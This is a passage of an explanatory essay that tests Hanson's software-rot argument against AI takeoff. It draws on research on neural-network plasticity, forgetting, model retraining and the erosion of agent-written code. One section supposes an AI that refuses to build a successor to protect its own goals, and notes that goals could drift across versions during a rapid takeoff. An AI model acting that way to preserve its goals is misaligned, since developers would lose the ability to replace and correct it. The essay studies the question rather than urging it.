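A third reader, who works with yeast, explained why making new things can be easier than repairing old ones. A system that survives by repair needs every repair to succeed, whereas a parent that makes many copies needs only one to work. If each repair has a 10 percent chance of failing, a system survives five repairs only 59 percent of the time. An AI that builds ten candidate successors, each with a 10 percent chance of working, gets at least one that works 65 percent of the time, if the chances are independent.

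The successor would also need what its predecessor had learned. In 2008, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge by translating it into a new form, so he thought knowledge could remain useful after its original architecture was abandoned. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different architectures could easily exchange what they had learned, but he thought a new system could learn it again from the original data, especially as computing became cheaper. If either was right, a successor could catch up with its predecessor, which would weaken the argument from rot.

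Hanson's views on software are less favorable to the successor, because he doubts that a total rewrite can catch up with a system still in use. But a project that is slow to rewrite its system loses its lead only if its rivals are faster.

In the Jane Street debate, Hanson argued that firms rarely keep secrets for long. If the leading project's main insights leaked, an outsider could build them into a clean system, without the tangle that the leader accumulated while finding them. The leader could also rebuild, and with better information, but established organizations are often slow to replace what already works. Hanson counts the "innovator's dilemma", in which successful firms lose out to newcomers, as a kind of rot.

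This is probably the best case for the fifth premise, and it depends on claims about secrecy and organizations that Hanson was already making in 2011. Yudkowsky replied then that an organization willing to spend enough can keep its secrets, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. If he was right, rot does little to stop a project willing to replace its own AI.

### Whether rot would come too late

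An AI might take off before it rotted, even without a successor. Hanson has guessed that an em would need replacing after a few subjective centuries, though in interviews he put its useful career at about one century. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective century takes about five weeks. A two-week takeoff would take less than forty subjective years, so a mind that aged like an em would still be in its prime at the end. A three-month takeoff would take about 250 subjective years, which is far longer than the career Hanson described in interviews but could still fall within a few centuries.

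Running the AI faster does not by itself answer the rot argument. At a million times human speed, a subjective century would pass in under an hour, but if rot comes from adaptation, the AI would have adapted as much in that time as it would in a century at human speed. A rapid local takeoff therefore depends on whether the AI can improve enough within one useful lifetime to overtake the rest of the world.

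Hanson's figures may also be the wrong ones, because he had in mind ems that learn and work as people do. An AI that kept rewriting its own design would change far more than a person does over a career, and might rot much sooner. But a project could divide its research among thousands of copies, so that none of them had to adapt much. It could also store an early version and restart from it when the current one became inflexible, much as Hanson expects people to replace old ems with fresh scans. The stored version would lack the later improvements, but the project could give it the results to study.

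### Keeping the same goals

The superintelligence in Hanson's post is supposed to keep improving and preserve its values forever. Replacing it with a new AI may threaten its values more than its continued improvement. Designers can test whether the new AI proves theorems or writes software as well as the old one. It is harder to check whether the two have the same goals, because AIs with different goals can behave alike until they face a choice where those goals favor different actions. If the old AI's goals are also spread through a tangled architecture, the designers may not know exactly what to copy.

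Yudkowsky wanted programmers to make AI safe by building a mind that could prove each change to itself correct, or at least not catastrophic. He accepted that this would slow the AI down, since it might have to delay an improvement until it had verified its goal system well enough. Hanson does not make this argument, but a complete replacement would need such a proof too, and the proof would be harder to construct if nobody could say how the old system worked.

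This could strengthen the case against a takeoff if an AI cared about its goals and could not verify that a successor would share them. It might then refuse to build one, and its own software would continue to rot. An AI or a company that cared less about the risk would go ahead, and the AI's abilities could keep growing while its goals drifted from one version to the next.

### Gradual improvement and starting over

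Hanson's remark that minds improve best gradually fits poorly with his view that old systems eventually get thrown away. If he is right about software rot, gradual change is what makes a system inflexible.

His conversation with Callard suggests a way to reconcile the two. He told her that whether we see growth or decay depends on the scale: life on Earth and human civilization have kept improving while individual organisms and empires declined. An economy of AIs could likewise improve gradually as newer AIs replaced worn-out ones. But the 2010 post was about redesigning a mind, so this does not fully resolve the conflict.

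In that post Hanson compared minds to cities, and in "More Than Death, Fear Decay" he says he knows of no data on whether cities age. New York has absorbed cars, telephones and computers without anyone rebuilding it from scratch. If an AI's mind is like a city, it may be able to keep adapting for a very long time, and the second premise looks doubtful. If the mind is more like ordinary software, the AI's owners will sometimes have to replace the whole design, and Hanson can't assume that nobody knows how to manage a vast redesign.

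He could answer that programmers who rewrite a service already know what it has to do and can learn from the old version, while Yudkowsky's AI would have to discover new principles of thinking. That distinction is fair, but an AI trying to escape rot needs only the easier kind of redesign. It could rebuild what it already does in a cleaner form and then go back to improving gradually.

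## Whether AI systems that learn would rot

Hanson's evidence about software comes from programs that people write and edit line by line. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which nobody edits that way. Instead, training adjusts a network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its simple units, in many small steps. A commenter on Hanson's 2016 Overcoming Bias post argued that this protects networks from rot. Half-finished changes usually break an ordinary program, but a half-retrained network still works, so training can move it gradually to a new task while it keeps much of what it learned before. Since tasks have a lot in common, the commenter expected reusing a network to work better than starting again.

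An unsigned reply, evidently from Hanson, granted that networks can have less architecture than ordinary programs but said "they still have some". He argued that humans are the best learners we know of, yet the systems they build become fragile with adaptation. Neural networks had not yet dealt with systems that complex, and he doubted they would do better than humans.

Hanson had a similar argument that year with Rafal Smigrodzki, a mailing-list correspondent. Smigrodzki thought people could clear the clutter out of an em's mind because brains are modular and organize themselves from a few basic principles. He pointed out that crude brain implants with a few hundred electrodes can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and part of the spinal cord. Hanson answered that this one result did not show that brains are more modular than most software. He also did not think that learning made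 a system easy to redesign. He said people given dozens of old statistical programs in machine code would struggle to extract a general version from them.

That comparison is about the code that does the learning, whereas the clutter Smigrodzki describes would be in what an em had learned. Nobody can experiment on ems, but researchers can test whether a neural network keeps learning and whether new learning damages what it learned earlier.

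### Loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when long training on earlier tasks makes it worse at learning new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant a network was learning less well. The networks got up to 88 percent of test images right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a much simpler linear model, and some did worse.

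Dohare and colleagues also tested whether it is better to keep training an existing network or start again with a new one. They trained a network to recognize five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train it on the earlier kinds. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. The existing network was better at first, as the commenter would have predicted. After 40 kinds it began to lose plasticity, and by the end it was 5 percent less accurate than the new one. This pattern roughly fits Hanson's hypothesis.

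But the cause looks different from the one Hanson described to Callard. Many units had become inactive or duplicated each other, so the network had fewer useful units to learn with. Nothing suggests that it had accumulated parts that must stay matched.

This kind of damage was also easy to repair. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least-used units to random starting values during training. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-image network while replacing about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 steps. A very small intervention was enough, at least in networks far smaller than today's language models, whereas Hanson thinks nobody can prevent rot at a reasonable cost.

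In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, which are mostly weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

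Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while an 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated that the decline begins after

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77 percent. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after roughly 9 trillion tokens. For one with a trillion, it gives about 540 trillion, some 86 times the size of the whole dataset from which they drew their text. That last figure extrapolates to a model 3,000 times larger than any they trained, so it is only a rough indication that very large models may be replaced long before they wear out.

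AI systems that learn may rot even when conditions don't change. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three small models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and these lost plasticity too. The largest fell below its starting performance after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The starting points came at different stages of training, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with repeated change speeding up a decline that long training causes anyway.

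When a network has lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things, partly resetting it can work better than starting again. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on one method of partial reset, includes an experiment in which language models went through two phases of training. It reports that models did worse in the second phase the longer they had trained in the first, and that the partial reset reduced the damage. Resetting every weight worked poorly. The blank model could not outperform the old one, so what a network has already learned can be more useful than a fresh network's greater ability to learn.

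### Forgetting and shared weights

Networks can also suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases earlier abilities. This differs from loss of plasticity, because a network that forgets may still learn new things well. But the cause of forgetting is closer to Hanson's mechanism. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, attribute it to all of a model's tasks sharing the same weights, so that changing them for one task interferes with the others. In Hanson's terms, such weights are architecture, because changing even one affects the rest of the system.

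Lin and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on a series of 1,000 trivia facts, then tested it on unrelated questions it could answer before. When they updated all the weights, its score on those questions fell by 89 percent. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71 percent.

Their own method cut the drop to 11 percent. They gave the model a million memory slots, only a few of which it uses for each token. To teach it a fact, they changed only the 500 or so slots that the model used heavily for that fact and seldom for ordinary text. This makes the model more modular and new facts something like Hanson's content. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the approach to existing language models and again finds little forgetting, although some tasks still involve a trade-off between learning and retention.

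This gives Smigrodzki some support, since it shows a learning system can change some memories while leaving most others intact. But Lin and colleagues designed their model to allow this, whereas an em would be stuck with the organization of a human brain. Adding facts is also an easy kind of change. An AI that improves itself would have to revise how it thinks, which these experiments did not test.

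*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch need maintenance. Over five years the models had to learn 25 product configurations without forgetting the ones still in production. Methods designed for continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives, which included a separate model for each configuration. Models that built on earlier learning therefore did better than models that started fresh, but 25 configurations may be too few to reveal a decline, because Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity may not appear over a small number of tasks.

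### How laboratories renew their models

AI companies mostly avoid these problems by not letting one network learn for very long. A language model first trains on an enormous amount of text, then is trained further, for example to follow instructions. The company then freezes its weights and releases it. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data, even though this can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

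When a company retrains a network, much more survives than when it abandons an old program, even though retraining looks like the replacement Hanson predicts. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2022), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares a network's training data and basic design to source code, the text that programmers write. Training is then like compiling, the automatic step that turns source code into a program a machine can run. By this analogy, a company that retrains a network is recompiling its software from source code it has kept.

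The basic design has lasted as well. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, all current frontier models use the Transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. Anthropic describes most progress since then as incremental, with researchers enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

Whether this is replacement or cumulative improvement depends on what counts as the system, as it did with an AI that builds its own successor. Each network has a short working life, but the data, code and methods that produce networks can improve for years. A company may also replace a network that hasn't rotted because it wants a larger one or a better design. Dohare and colleagues say that adding data to a trained network usually works badly, but they describe this as a problem of balancing new data against old, which could affect even a fairly new network.

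Retraining from scratch removes any stiffness in the old weights, so if rot builds up at an AI company, it is more likely to be in what carries over from one model to the next. That may include the training process. Lin and colleagues observe that as models go through more rounds of training, it becomes harder to preserve what they learned in earlier ones. Each round depends on the results of those before it, so changing an early round could require changing all the later ones, as with the matched parts of the online shop.

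### Code that AI agents maintain

The code around the models also carries over, and AI now writes much of it. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, wrote the report (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

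More code does not mean code that is easy to change. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the time of the report, though not all agreed. One employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and they realize how little they understand of their own recent work. Parnas blamed this kind of ignorance for software aging.

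*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well code holds up when AI agents, which can edit files and run programs by themselves, keep extending it. The agents were given 36 programming problems that each grew in three to eight stages, and at each later stage an agent had to build on its own earlier code. In one problem, the agent wrote a tool for searching Python code, then had to add support for other languages and more complex kinds of search.

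Orlanski and colleagues measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. It rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of 473 projects from public code repositories, and rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' runs. One agent let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 by adding nearly identical code for each new option. The average cost of completing a stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the agents' initial code, but with one exception did not stop the decline.

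The rising cost is hard to interpret because the later stages may have been harder and the programs were larger by then. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for task difficulty in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from open-source projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once on the original developers' code up to that point and once on code containing the agent's own earlier changes.

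Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work than when they built on the developers'. The gap grew from 4.0 points for the second change to 7.2 for the third, as it might if the code were rotting. Pan and colleagues conclude, however, that agents mainly leave behind broken behavior, and that their working code is no harder to build on. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier code already failed tests it should have passed, often because the agent had got the previous task wrong or produced no usable change. When the earlier code passed its tests, the agents did at least about as well on their own code as on the developers'.

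This is good evidence against the idea that AI-written code is especially prone to rot. It is weaker evidence about Hanson's hypothesis, under which the developers' code should rot too. If both versions became harder to change at the same rate, comparing them would show no difference. The yearly rise in effort that Graves and Mockus estimated was also spread over hundreds of changes, so an experiment with only three could easily miss a similar rise.

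In both experiments, the agent began each task with no memory of the previous ones and had to work out the program's design from the code. That is close to Parnas's "ignorant surgery", so some of the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues saw might disappear if agents kept good records of their decisions. Agents also allow a better test for rot, because researchers could give identical copies of one agent similar tasks at many points in a program's history and see whether the later tasks take more work. Human programmers gain experience as a program ages, which can hide its decline.

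### Whether AI makes it easier to start again

In his 2025 interview, Hanson discussed AI and programming mainly as an economist. He expected AI to make programmers more productive and, at least at first, better paid, because the demand for software is "almost limitless", he said in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*. According to Scalable Path, he also argued that very few systems last 40 to 50 years without a complete restart. He warned that if the world's population and economy shrink, there may be too little money to maintain the software people now rely on. Neither account of the interview includes a prediction that AI will slow rot or make rewrites succeed.

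Greater productivity would not by itself change how often owners should replace their software. If AI made all programming ten times cheaper, the owners in the toy model of rot and replacement would still do best to rebuild after about 37 changes. They would pay a tenth as much overall, and rot would account for the same share of the cost. Replacement becomes more attractive only if rebuilding gets cheaper relative to ordinary changes.

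The engineer Charity Majors thinks something like this has happened. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Majors writes that in 2025 code went from something programmers carefully preserved to something they could discard and regenerate. But an engineer's essay on tianpan.co (2026) argues that the main difficulty in a rebuild is now making sure the new system does everything the old one did, including things nobody wrote down. Because rewrites are so easy to begin, a company may start five, finish none, and have to maintain the partial replacements as well as the original.

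In *My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get*, the programmer Willison (2026) shares Hanson's doubts about rewrites and adds that often nobody fully understands what the old system does. Willison would rather add automated tests to the old system and then refactor selected parts. AI could make such refactoring easy enough to repeat indefinitely, as long as it doesn't become less effective each time.

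There are early signs that agents can help with this kind of work. Fowler describes how the programmer Ian Johnson restructured an old web application that had no tests. After about three months and 258 sets of changes, it had a clear structure and automated checks, and an AI agent could work on it reliably. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But in Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software*, Edward Anderson Jr., a professor at the University of Texas, warns that hasty use of AI is risky in old systems, which are often full of shortcuts.

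Anthropic's example shows that an agent can clear a backlog of errors, but fixing errors doesn't necessarily make code easier to change. Johnson's project is closer to what Hanson doubts, since it made an old program easier to work on without replacing it. To show that refactoring can hold off rot indefinitely, someone would have to refactor the same program again after years of further changes and find that it took no more work than the first time.
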